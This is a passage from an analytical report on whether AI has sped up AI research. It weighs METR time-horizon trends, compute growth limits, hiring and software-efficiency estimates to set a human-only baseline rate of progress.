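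What has happened since is awkward for the one-off argument. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, and METR's doubling time in November 2026 was 3.6 months, almost exactly the pace that was supposed to be temporary. The prediction still has a year to run. And a steady total could conceal a falling default if AI's help grew just as the gains from reinforcement learning shrank. Other one-off gains could have filled the gap too. Todd suggests that Anthropic may have increased training compute by an unusually large amount for its Mythos model, which cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor. That would bring later progress forward without raising the lasting rate. (Whether compute can keep growing at all is a separate problem, which the next section takes up.)

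The usual reply is that every period has had a similar gain. Developers first scaled up training on internet text from a low base, later taught models to follow instructions, and then found reinforcement learning. Each looks like a lucky one-off in hindsight, and anyone who predicted the end of progress at any of those points would have been wrong. Todd notes that the faster ECI trend began in early 2024, when many people were saying that training on more text had stopped producing much improvement. Even *METR Time Horizons*, which expects a slowdown, treats reinforcement learning as evidence that companies can find new ways to raise capabilities using a fraction of their training compute.

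The argument that every period has had its one-off gain is a good reply to anyone who thinks the default is close to zero, but a much weaker defence of the 2024–25 pace. The slower years before 2024 would have had such gains too, and their pace would already include them, so the argument supports averaging over several gains. A forecaster who uses the 2024–25 pace as the default has to believe that new gains will be as frequent and as large as in those two years.

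In a rough calculation where the 2024–25 pace is 1.0 and the earlier pace is 0.5, the default depends on how often gains as large as reinforcement learning occur. If another never comes, the default is 0.5. If such gains are under way half the time, it averages 0.75, and it reaches 1.0 only if each begins as the last one ends. There has been one clear case since 2019, so nobody can estimate the frequency with much confidence. But the fact that gains have happened before is not enough to justify assuming there will be no gaps between them.

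### Could the scale have created the break?

Claiming that progress has accelerated means comparing gains at the bottom of a scale with gains near the top, so the units need to mean the same thing in both places. Hours plainly don't, because the minor update from Opus 4.5 (five hours) to Opus 4.6 (12 hours) would then count as more progress than all previous AI research. Taking logarithms avoids that absurdity by treating every doubling as an equal step, though whether the steps are equal is an empirical question.

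*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates how hard each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI, based on which of 26 AI systems solved it, then fits a flexible curve relating difficulty to the time humans take. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

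The flat stretch can't explain the 2024 break in METR's chart, even though the leading models were passing through it that year. METR's method fits one straight relationship to all the tasks, so a model's estimated horizon also depends on its results on tasks well outside that stretch. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each system without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to the horizons from METR's method, so METR's chart is already much like a chart of ability. Converting the scores into horizons with the more accurate curve would make progress through the flat stretch look even faster.

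Both methods could be distorted because they assume that short and long tasks separate strong systems from weak ones equally sharply. A long task is often a chain of short steps, so small improvements at each step compound. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish ten steps 35% of the time. At 95% per step, it will finish 60% of the time. The same improvement raises the success rate by 5 percentage points on a one-step task and 25 on a ten-step task. If systems improved steadily but moved from short tasks to long ones around 2024, their measured progress could speed up anyway.

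The ECI has more protection against this because each benchmark has its own slope. But the estimates depend on having models tested on both old and new benchmarks. People also design benchmarks to distinguish between the models of the day. If newer benchmarks emphasise the multi-step mathematics and coding at which reasoning models excel, the index increasingly measures what those models do best. The time horizon has a similar bias, so the agreement between the two measures about 2024 is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The straight line on WeirdML V2 fits this explanation, but it fits Epoch AI's explanation about training just as well.

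Changing the tasks is enough to change the measured trend. METR's January revision used largely the same models but shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, a 26% faster pace. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The ratio between periods hardly changed, though. Progress since 2024 was 1.52 times as fast as progress since 2023 on the old tasks, and 1.48 times as fast on the new ones. A multiplier is more trustworthy than either of the rates it compares, as long as both rates come from the same tasks. The comparison with 2019 doesn't meet that condition, because METR never ran GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks and had to carry over their old scores.

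Errors in the human times are less of a problem. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend (ErnestScribbler, 2026)* reanalyzed the trend to allow for failed human attempts, small samples and guessed times. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28–47%, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. An error that makes every horizon too long by the same factor does not affect the doubling time. The untested exception is that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short, and the true horizons of recent models would be longer than reported. Correcting for that would make the trend steeper.

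The scale is least reliable at the level of difficulty current models have reached. METR's older tasks only go up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship between time and difficulty should stay the same for longer ones. Beyond that point, it could be unusually flat or unusually steep. METR (2026) adds, in a January note on the limitations of time horizons, that nobody has precisely defined the larger population of tasks its set is drawn from, so different reasonable ways of extending the set could give quite different trends. For example, the existing tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. An apparent sudden change of pace in 2026 could therefore come from the new tasks, and a real change could also go unnoticed.

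*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures for real work inside companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap of any size wouldn't affect the growth rate. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted, which would mean that benchmarks exaggerate the current pace. Five months of data aren't enough to tell whether benchmarks also exaggerated the pace in 2023 or 2024, which we would need to know to correct the multiplier.

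Todd prefers revenue, which is harder to game. The combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth would speed up as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company's growth rate changed. An index of the best available model has the same weakness, since its slope can change when a different company takes the lead.

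### The years from 2023 to 2025

A fair baseline should come from years when AI gave researchers little help, when companies worked roughly as they do now, and when progress was sometimes fast and sometimes slow. The years before 2023 meet the first condition best, but METR's record for them consists of three models, built with training methods and budgets very different from today's. A baseline starting in 2024 includes the most relevant models but covers only a period of fast progress.

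The best compromise seems to be a baseline from 2023 to late 2025. It includes both the slow period after GPT-4 and the arrival of reasoning models, and METR measured all of it on the same tasks. AI probably did little to speed up progress in those years. Todd estimates that even the Mythos model, in 2026, made overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. The doubling time was 131 days measured from 2023 and 89 days measured from 2024, so the pace since 2023 was 68% of the pace since 2024. On METR's old tasks, it was 66%. In the rough calculation above, a default of two thirds corresponds to a gain like reinforcement learning being under way about a third of the time.

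This estimate could easily be too low. GPT-4 was exceptional when it was released, and a trend that starts from an unusually strong model will look flatter than it should. The estimate also relies on only one slow period and one fast one. If progress had been accelerating smoothly since before 2023, which is consistent with some of Epoch AI's curves, the fast years would be a better guide to later progress.

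The choice of baseline years matters for METR's finding that Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled. Mowshowitz gives the baseline for that finding as March 2024 to October 2025, which falls almost entirely within the industry's fast years. If Anthropic's record had followed the industry's, its default rate would be about two thirds of the rate in that period, and the speed-up due to AI would be closer to threefold than twofold.

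## Is compute growth slowing, and would progress slow with it?

Any baseline drawn from past years assumes that compute will keep growing as it did then. The leading AI companies have roughly quadrupled their compute every year, and they can't do that for much longer unless AI transforms the economy. If progress depends on compute as closely as some models assume, the default rate of progress will fall when compute growth slows. As of late 2026, compute growth has slowed in the chip market but not clearly at the leading companies. A slowdown therefore matters more for forecasts of 2028 and later than for judging whether AI has already sped up research.

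### How fast is compute growing?

Published growth rates for "AI compute" range from 2.5-fold to fivefold a year because they measure different things. All the estimates in this table come from Epoch AI.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | about 5x | since 2020 |
| OpenAI's total compute | about 4x | 2024 and 2025 |
| World stock of AI compute | about 3x | 2025 |
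| Compute of the chips sold each quarter | 2.5x | since 2024 |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6x | latest year |

The growth figure for training runs has become the least certain. In 2024, Epoch AI put growth at four- to fivefold a year, and at 4.2-fold a year since 2018 for models among the ten largest at release. Its newer summary gives about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. But companies rarely disclose the compute behind closed models, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) has only limited data on them after early 2025, so outsiders can't tell whether the trend held through 2026.

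Part of that growth came from longer training runs, and runs can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and will reach about nine months around 2027. Beyond that, longer runs aren't worthwhile, partly because the company would miss better algorithms that arrive during training. If training time stopped growing, compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, close to the 3.5-fold that Redwood Research projected.

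The computing power of chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since, according to Epoch AI. Growth in the total stock of chips slows later because the stock accumulates past sales. If annual sales are 1, 6, 15 and then 37.5, the stock made up of those sales grows sevenfold, then 3.1-fold, then 2.7-fold, and its growth gradually approaches 2.5-fold. The tripling of the world stock in 2025 is therefore consistent with the earlier slowdown in sales growth. Sales growth may have slowed further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Meanwhile, the computing power of the Google-designed chips that Broadcom ships doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

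OpenAI's compute has grown faster than the world's, so its share has risen. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts the company's electricity figures into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips and gets 103,000 at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. For 2026, only spending data are available. Epoch AI puts growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Chips usually deliver about 30% more computation per dollar each year, so compute would grow 5.2-fold at Anthropic and 3.9-fold at OpenAI. But the hourly price of renting chips rose by about 30% in early 2026. If the companies paid the higher prices for all their compute, it would grow only 3.1-fold at Anthropic and 2.3-fold at OpenAI, so a modest slowdown at OpenAI could already be under way.

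Serving customers also takes up much of this compute. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. If research's share fell from two thirds to a half, for example, research compute grew 3.4-fold in a year when total compute grew 4.5-fold. When a company's products sell well, its research compute can therefore grow more slowly than its data centres.

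Even within research, the training runs that produce released models account for a small part of compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put their share at about 10% for OpenAI in 2024, 23% for the Chinese company MiniMax and 12% for its rival Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. No public series tracks experiment compute over time, though it would be the most useful figure for estimating the default rate.

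The best current figure against a slowdown is the growth in capacity to run AI agents, which rose 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. The same amount of computing power can therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Only some of that gain raises the default rate of progress, which excludes agents' help with research. But reinforcement learning also consists largely of running a model, which has to attempt a task many times before the developer can reward the good attempts. To that extent, the same chips now provide more training than the growth in raw computing capacity implies.

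### The limits on chips, money and power

A company whose compute grows faster than the world's chip supply will eventually run out of chips to rent from others. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five years, after which their compute can grow only about as fast as the world total.

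Total spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, or about 3% of US GDP. Once the leading companies have used up their headroom, quadrupling compute each year would require the industry to more than double that spending annually. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically. Compute bought with the resulting revenue from AI customers would still count towards the default rate, which excludes only AI's help with research.

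Lenders have been surprisingly willing to finance AI compute. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have since lent nearly $50 billion for the project, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Broadcom guarantees part of this debt, but investors lent $4.5 billion without a guarantee, at 8.5% interest. Financial strain is more visible at the five largest cloud companies. In June, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* found that their capital spending was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Further growth in spending would then depend on borrowing or cash reserves.

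Construction takes longer to arrange than funding. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Buying chips takes about half a year, building a data centre one to two years, and building a new chip factory four to five. Large US power plants have historically taken two to six years. OpenAI's spending had been growing 2.2-fold a year, a trend that would have given it a trillion-dollar cluster in 2030. With the added delays, it would get one in about 2035. OpenAI has since planned to triple its spending in 2026, to about $50 billion, which shows that the slowdown hadn't begun a year after the estimate. The estimate could still be right, because the longest delays apply at several times that scale.

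Redwood Research estimated in May 2025 that AI chips used about 15% of chip factory capacity, so their production could double fewer than three times before the industry needed new factories. It expected compute growth to slow by around 2029. The limit on factory capacity implies a slowdown at roughly the same time.

### A model in which progress follows compute

Slower compute growth lowers the default only as far as progress depends on it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* derives a strong form of that dependence from two equations. One relates capability to effective compute:

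Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the factor by which better algorithms multiply the value of that compute. F can be any smooth function. The other equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experiment compute, λ measures how much extra experiments speed up research, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives

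growth rate of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

If experiment compute stayed constant, the growth rate of A would keep falling as A got larger. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at the point where E^λ and A^β grow equally fast. Should A grow more slowly than that, E^λ pulls ahead and research speeds up. Should A grow faster, A^β pulls ahead and research slows. At the balance point,

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

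So a company has to keep expanding its experiments for its algorithms to improve at a constant rate. A one-off doubling of experiment compute speeds up that improvement only temporarily.

Now suppose that each 1% increase in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by γ per cent. Effective compute is A times C, so their growth rates add:

growth rate of Y = γ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A)

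If training and experiment compute both grow at rate g, this becomes

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

The paper assumes that the time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model requires a constant γ. The coefficient of g is then constant too, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

The paper estimates γ at 0.454 from the Llama and Qwen models, and cites an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With compute growing fourfold a year, g is the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39. The time horizon then grows at a rate of 1.23 a year and doubles every 6.8 months, close to the seven months METR originally measured. If compute doubled each year instead of quadrupling, the horizon would take 13.6 months to double.

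### The seven-year delay

To project dates, the paper uses OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by *The Information*, and assumes that computation per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about the usual pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 rather than 2029. At 80% reliability, it reaches that horizon seven years later than a simple extrapolation of the trend suggests.

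The delay is longer at 80% because models reach that standard later, so more of the remaining progress happens at the slower pace. Suppose progress drops to a third of its usual speed from 2028 on. A milestone due in 2029 would then take three years from 2028 instead of one, a delay of two years, while a milestone due in 2031 would take nine years instead of three, a delay of six.

The result is sensitive to the shape of F. In the Llama and Qwen data, the gains from compute flatten for the largest models. Some of this may be because Meta trained Llama models of every size on the same amount of text, but a slight flattening remains after the paper corrects for that. When the forecast includes the remaining flattening, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven. But two families of openly available models are weak evidence for such a large change.

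So far, compute has roughly followed the path the paper assumed, but the time horizon has grown faster than its model would predict. OpenAI's compute more than quadrupled in 2025 and its planned spending tripled in 2026, which would imply a doubling time of about seven months. METR's figure in November 2026 was 3.6 months. With the values of γ and λ/β above, compute would have to grow nearly 14-fold a year to produce that pace.

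If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in early 2026, it reaches one working month, or 167 hours, in spring 2027. Even from 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's confidence interval, it gets there by late summer. A compute slowdown that starts in 2028 would come too late to delay that milestone. It would still delay longer horizons and higher reliability, though models would already be much more advanced when it began.

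AI's help with research, which the model isn't meant to cover, may explain some of the gap. It can't explain all of it, because the 40% acceleration that Epoch AI found began in October 2024, when agents were still weak. OpenAI's compute was also growing at about the same rate then as it would the next year. Some factor multiplying g must therefore have increased, perhaps because reasoning training made each unit of compute more valuable (a later section examines that possibility).

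If that increase lasts, a slowdown would be less severe in absolute terms. Suppose fourfold compute growth now doubles the time horizon every 3.6 months without any help from AI. Halving compute growth would lengthen the doubling time to 7.2 months, about the average since 2019. The default rate would then have halved relative to the recent pace but hardly changed relative to the long-run average.

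### A model without researchers

The model excludes AI labour by design, so it describes a default rate and isn't a forecast of what will happen. The paper explicitly restricts its results to a world without a "software-only singularity", a scenario where AI systems doing research improve AI so fast that progress keeps accelerating without more compute.

However, the main version also leaves out human researchers. If experiment compute were the only input to algorithmic progress, neither human nor AI researchers would affect it, and the AI-caused speed-up would always be 1.0. It would be inconsistent to use that version to argue for a low default and then credit AI researchers with the difference between the default and the observed pace.

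An appendix avoids this problem by adding researchers to the second equation. It gives labour a weight of about two thirds and experiment compute one third, and assumes that the workforce grows 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's has. Halving compute growth then reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The reduction stays large partly because training compute still slows, and partly because compute was growing much faster than the workforce before the slowdown.

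In this version, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, AI would have to multiply effective research labour by an extra factor of about 4.2 every year to keep the time horizon on its old path. If AI made researchers four times as productive and then stopped improving, it would offset only about a year of the slower compute growth.

### Did compute drive the algorithms?

The historical record can't show that experiment compute caused algorithmic progress, because nearly everything else at AI companies grew exponentially at the same time. Growth in staff, spending, data or published ideas fits the exponential trend in algorithmic progress about as well. If hiring was the main cause, algorithmic progress would continue when compute growth slowed, and only the contribution from training compute would shrink.

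Comparing companies' progress with their compute spending doesn't settle the question either. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year and Z.ai $216 million, against about $5 billion at OpenAI. But Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the frontier can learn from published work, rumours and the outputs of better models. Its progress therefore depends partly on experiments that its competitors paid for.

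The period from 2023 to 2025 is a more useful test, because the growth of training runs stalled for many of the models people used. In May 2025, Redwood Research noted that apart from xAI's Grok 3 and the soon-to-be-withdrawn GPT-4.5, companies seemed not to have released anything with much more training compute than GPT-4. OpenAI's o3 probably used about as much again for reinforcement learning, making its total about double GPT-4's after two years, when the old trend would have given at least a 16-fold increase. If experiment compute kept quadrupling, the model predicts progress at about 60% of the usual pace, with the time horizon doubling every 11 months. It actually doubled about every five months from GPT-4 to o3.

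Progress didn't need ever-larger training runs in those years. It may still have needed more experiments, since OpenAI's total compute was growing fast throughout and researchers had to discover and test reasoning training. The period is also short and includes what may have been a one-off gain. But the period is evidence against the full proportional slowdown, at least when a compute shortage limits training runs but not experiments.

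The next table shows how far the default rate of progress would fall under each assumption. A value of 1.0 is the pace with fourfold compute growth, and the last column assumes that software accounts for half of that pace.

| Compute growth per year | Comparable to | Default if software slows in proportion | Default if software keeps its pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | OpenAI in 2024 and 2025 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
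| 3x | World stock in 2025 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| 2.5x | Chip sales since 2024 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| 2x | Half the old growth rate | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1.3x | Constant spending, better chips | 0.19 | 0.59 |

If the leading companies can soon grow only as fast as current chip sales, the default falls to between 0.66 and 0.83. Experiments and researchers surely both matter to some extent, so about 0.75 seems reasonable. The last row would require investment growth to collapse, and even then it would apply only in the long run, because new chips would add to the existing stock for years.

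### How soon would progress slow?

Companies can keep their training runs growing at the usual rate for a while by taking compute away from experiments, but this slows the research behind later models. Suppose research compute starts doubling each year instead of quadrupling, but a company keeps quadrupling the 10% that it spends on final training runs. That share rises to 20% after one year, 40% after two and 80% after three. Experiment compute still grows 1.8-fold in the first year and 1.5-fold in the second, and under the model, progress in those years runs at about 70% of its usual pace rather than 50%. In the third year, experiment compute would have to shrink by a third.

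Research also takes time to respond to a change in compute growth. In the model, the rate of algorithmic progress moves halfway to its new long-run value in about six months if experiment compute is quadrupling each year, and in about a year if it is doubling (taking λ as 1). The paper's projection treats the adjustment as immediate. Redwood Research guesses that AI progress would slow two or three years after compute growth does. If that is right and compute growth slows in 2029, the default rate would stay near its current level until 2031 or 2032, and a forecast that lowers it from 2028 would place later milestones too late.

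## Would human researchers alone have kept up the pace?

Human researchers did nearly all the work behind AI progress up to 2025, so the trend from those years is close to a human-only rate. But that rate depended partly on leading AI companies more than doubling their staff every year. If staff numbers had grown half as fast, the default rate of progress would probably have been 5–20% lower.

### Why a steady pace needs more researchers

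Improvements usually get harder to find once the easy ones are gone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) points out that keeping growth stable has taken more and more research in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the problem with a toy model in which researchers write papers, and enough papers double the efficiency of AI software. Suppose the first doubling takes 2 papers, the second 6 and the third 18. A team that wants a doubling every two months then has to triple in size each time. If the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, it only has to grow by half each time. (The researchers in the toy model are AIs, but the arithmetic is the same for people.)

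Forethought summarises how quickly research gets harder in a number called r. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the work done so far, doubles once. At r = 1, each doubling of software takes twice as much work as the one before. At r = 2 it takes 1.4 times as much, and at r = 0.5 four times as much. As long as effort grows steadily,

growth rate of software = r × growth rate of research effort

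This is the equation for algorithms from the previous section, with r in place of λ/β and all research effort in place of experiment compute.

If a lab's software becomes three times as efficient every year, its efficiency grows at a continuous rate of ln 3, or 1.10. With r at 1.4, research effort has to grow at 1.10 ÷ 1.4 = 0.78, which is 2.2-fold a year. If people are the only input, a lab that starts with 1,000 researchers needs 2,200 after one year, 4,800 after two and 10,500 after three to keep improving at the same rate. At r = 1 it would have to triple its staff every year, and at r = 0.5 it would have to increase its staff ninefold every year.

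If the lab stopped hiring at 1,000, it would keep making progress, but more and more slowly:

share of the old pace after t years = 1 ÷ (1 + g × t)

Here g is the rate at which effort had been growing. With g at 0.78, the pace falls to 56% after one year and 39% after two. The formula doesn't depend on r, because r affects a lab's progress equally in both periods.

People usually quote r to predict whether progress would keep accelerating if AIs did all the research. It would if r were above 1, because better software would mean more or better researchers. Better software doesn't create more humans, so that threshold has no special meaning for a human workforce, and the progress of a fixed team of people slows down even at r = 2.

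### How large is r?

Forethought estimates r for algorithms of all kinds by dividing their median improvement on large datasets, 28% a year, by growth in the number of US programmers and computer science graduates, about 7% a year. This gives an r of about 4, though Forethought warns that the figure deserves a lot of scepticism. Estimates for particular fields are mostly lower, at 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4), 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 0.8 for computer chess.

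Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as a proxy for effort. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with large uncertainty. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, list 90% intervals for the three fields that together span 0.4 to 3.2.

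Counting papers misses ideas that come from elsewhere, such as the residual connections in language models, which owe a lot to computer vision. If the missing research grew more slowly than the counted research, the true r is higher. Another error would make the true r lower, and it seems more serious to me than it may look. Compute grew quickly throughout the period, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger experiments and training runs.

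 Forethought allows for this by cutting its best guess from 1–4 to 0.5–2 if compute stays fixed.

Ho and Whitfill's second method is more useful for the default rate, because it uses the inputs of an actual company. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's staff grew at a rate of 0.85 a year (2.3-fold) and its compute spending at 1.3 (3.7-fold). Compute gets a weight of 0.67, roughly its share of research spending, on the reasoning that a company divides its money according to what each input adds. With software growing at 1.1 (threefold), this gives

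growth rate of research effort = 0.33 × 0.85 + 0.67 × 1.3 = 1.15

r = 1.1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.96

On these numbers, people supplied only about a quarter of the growth in effort. If OpenAI had stopped hiring while its compute kept growing, its software progress would eventually have settled at 76% of the old pace. The appendix to the compute-slowdown paper gives labour a weight of two thirds instead of one third, and the same hiring freeze would then reduce software progress to 43% of the old pace. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of developing models, which supports the lower weight.

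Hiring can't continue at its recent rate for long. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that AI companies' headcount has grown about 2.4-fold a year since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. A company with 3,000 researchers that grew even 2.3-fold a year would have about 190,000 after five years. Forethought guesses that hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do AI software research of any kind, and most of them don't work on the most advanced systems.

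Total headcount also includes salespeople and lawyers, so the number of researchers may have grown more slowly. And if a company now hires fewer researchers because AI does some of their work, the default should include more hiring than the company actually did.

### How fast has software improved?

Slower hiring matters more if software accounts for more of overall progress. The older estimate is that software improves about threefold a year, meaning that the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls by two thirds. It comes from language models released between 2012 and 2023 and covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI compared it with newer estimates:

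| Method | Software gain per year | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, 2012–2023, pretraining only | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Compute-slowdown paper | 3x | 2x to 40x |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, main method | 6x | 2x to 50x |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, simpler regression | 20x | 7x to 40x |
| Cheapest model at each capability level | 16x | 2x to 200x, around a best guess of 20x |
| Ho's overall guess | 10x | 2x to 50x |

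The fifth row comes from a December 2025 analysis of models released since 2023. For each of several scores on a capability index, the analysis measures how quickly the least training compute any model had used to reach that score fell. The median decline across scores is 16-fold a year. The headline figure, a weighted average, is nearly 60-fold.

Results for individual scores range from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, so neither summary is precise. Some of the lines rest on two or three models released close together. In an extreme example from Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to more than 240 million-fold over a year.

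Ho gives several reasons why the estimates differ by up to a factor of ten. Companies rarely publish their training compute, and benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend. Statistical models can use more of the data, but they require assumptions. One of Ho's own papers assumed that every company had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that without this assumption, the growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the paper's estimate.

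The estimates also cover different kinds of work. The threefold figure mostly leaves out post-training, which includes the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. The newer figures include some post-training, but they may also count progress from training models to do well on benchmarks.

### Catching up is easier than leading

The 60-fold figure measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls after some company first reaches it. The default rate depends on frontier progress, which is how much advances in software improve the most capable models. Nobody can measure frontier progress directly, because that would require knowing how well an old method would have performed with a huge budget that it never received.

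A company that is catching up knows that the goal is achievable and often knows roughly how its rival got there. It can also train on the outputs of the better model, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and needed only 3% of its training compute. Analysts usually count only the compute used to train the smaller model and ignore the compute used to train the larger one, so distillation looks like an enormous gain in efficiency. Distillation helps the company with the best model much less, because it has no better model to copy.

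A default rate of 60-fold is therefore almost certainly too high. Threefold is probably too low for recent years, since it leaves out post-training. Ho's guess of tenfold is reasonable, though he says it might change from day to day.

Even tenfold is surprisingly fast if it all came from new algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model's software would be about a million times as efficient. Yet their basic designs are fairly similar. Ho thinks that much of the difference came from better data, drawing on an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge. Developers moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text, and then to synthetic data aimed at the tasks they wanted models to do well. (Some of the rest may come from algorithms that work better at larger scales, which the next section discusses.)

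If better data drove much of the progress, human researchers were less important than the usual models imply. A company can buy more data without hiring more researchers, and the data vendor Surge AI had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025. But synthetic data comes from AI models, so it belongs in a human-only baseline only if the definition allows AI the "static role" that Kokotajlo and Lifland gave it. A stricter definition would exclude synthetic data, and the default could then be much lower.

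### What slower hiring would do to the default

Faster software progress means software produced more of overall AI progress and training compute produced less. With training compute growing 4.5-fold a year, software accounts for 42% of progress if it improves threefold a year and 60% if it improves tenfold. Faster software progress doesn't imply a faster default rate, because time horizons and benchmark scores measure overall progress separately.

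The table shows the default rate if compute kept growing as before but staff grew 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.3-fold, which halves the staff growth rate. A value of 1.0 is the old pace.

| Software gain per year | Default if labour has a weight of one third | Default if labour has a weight of two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 10x | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 20x | 0.92 | 0.81 |

These are long-run values, which the default would take a year or more to reach. A complete hiring freeze would double each loss, so the default would be 0.85 or 0.66 with tenfold software progress. Since spending data support the lower weight for labour, a modest slowdown in hiring would probably reduce the default by less than 10%. The previous section estimated a larger reduction, to about 0.75, for a slowdown in compute.

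### How much AI help is already in the trend?

If AI was already helping in the baseline years, human researchers alone would have been slower than the trend. The late-2024 survey of four researchers covered only algorithmic progress, and their median estimate was that AI sped it up by a factor of 1.15. If software supplied half of overall progress, that speedup raised the total by about 7.5%. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the survey answers were too high.

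Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave lower figures in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He guessed that coding models were speeding up the company's progress by 15–20%, and said the speedup six months earlier had been about 5%, which was too little to matter. He has little reason to understate how much coding models help, since his company sells them.

A 5% speed-up in overall progress is compatible with much larger gains in programming. Several AI researchers told Forethought that GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, roughly doubled their productivity when writing code. If coding took a third of their time, they would work 1.2 times as fast overall. If labour and experiment compute were equally important, software progress would then be 1.1 times as fast, and overall progress about 1.05 times as fast.

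Some evidence suggests the gain was smaller still. Patel asked Amodei about a study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI tools but got about 20% less done. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that in February 2025, estimates of AI's effect on engineering work were not clearly above zero.

The correction to METR's result is therefore small. METR's baseline for Anthropic ended in October 2025. If AI made progress 3% faster on average during the baseline period, the human-only pace was 0.97 rather than 1.0. Dividing the current pace of 1.9 by 0.97 gives an AI-caused speed-up of 1.96. Even if AI had added 15% throughout the baseline period, the speed-up would be only 2.2.

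The correction grows quickly for baselines that include 2026. By Amodei's figures, the human-only pace in February was already 13–17% below Anthropic's actual pace, so using that month as a baseline misses this part of AI's contribution.

### Could AI replace the growth in human effort?

By 2026, AI was helping enough to raise the possibility that progress could stay on trend without more researchers or compute. Cunningham and colleagues test this by multiplying three quantities:

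- the return to research, which is r
- the percentage increase in research effort from one more point on the ECI
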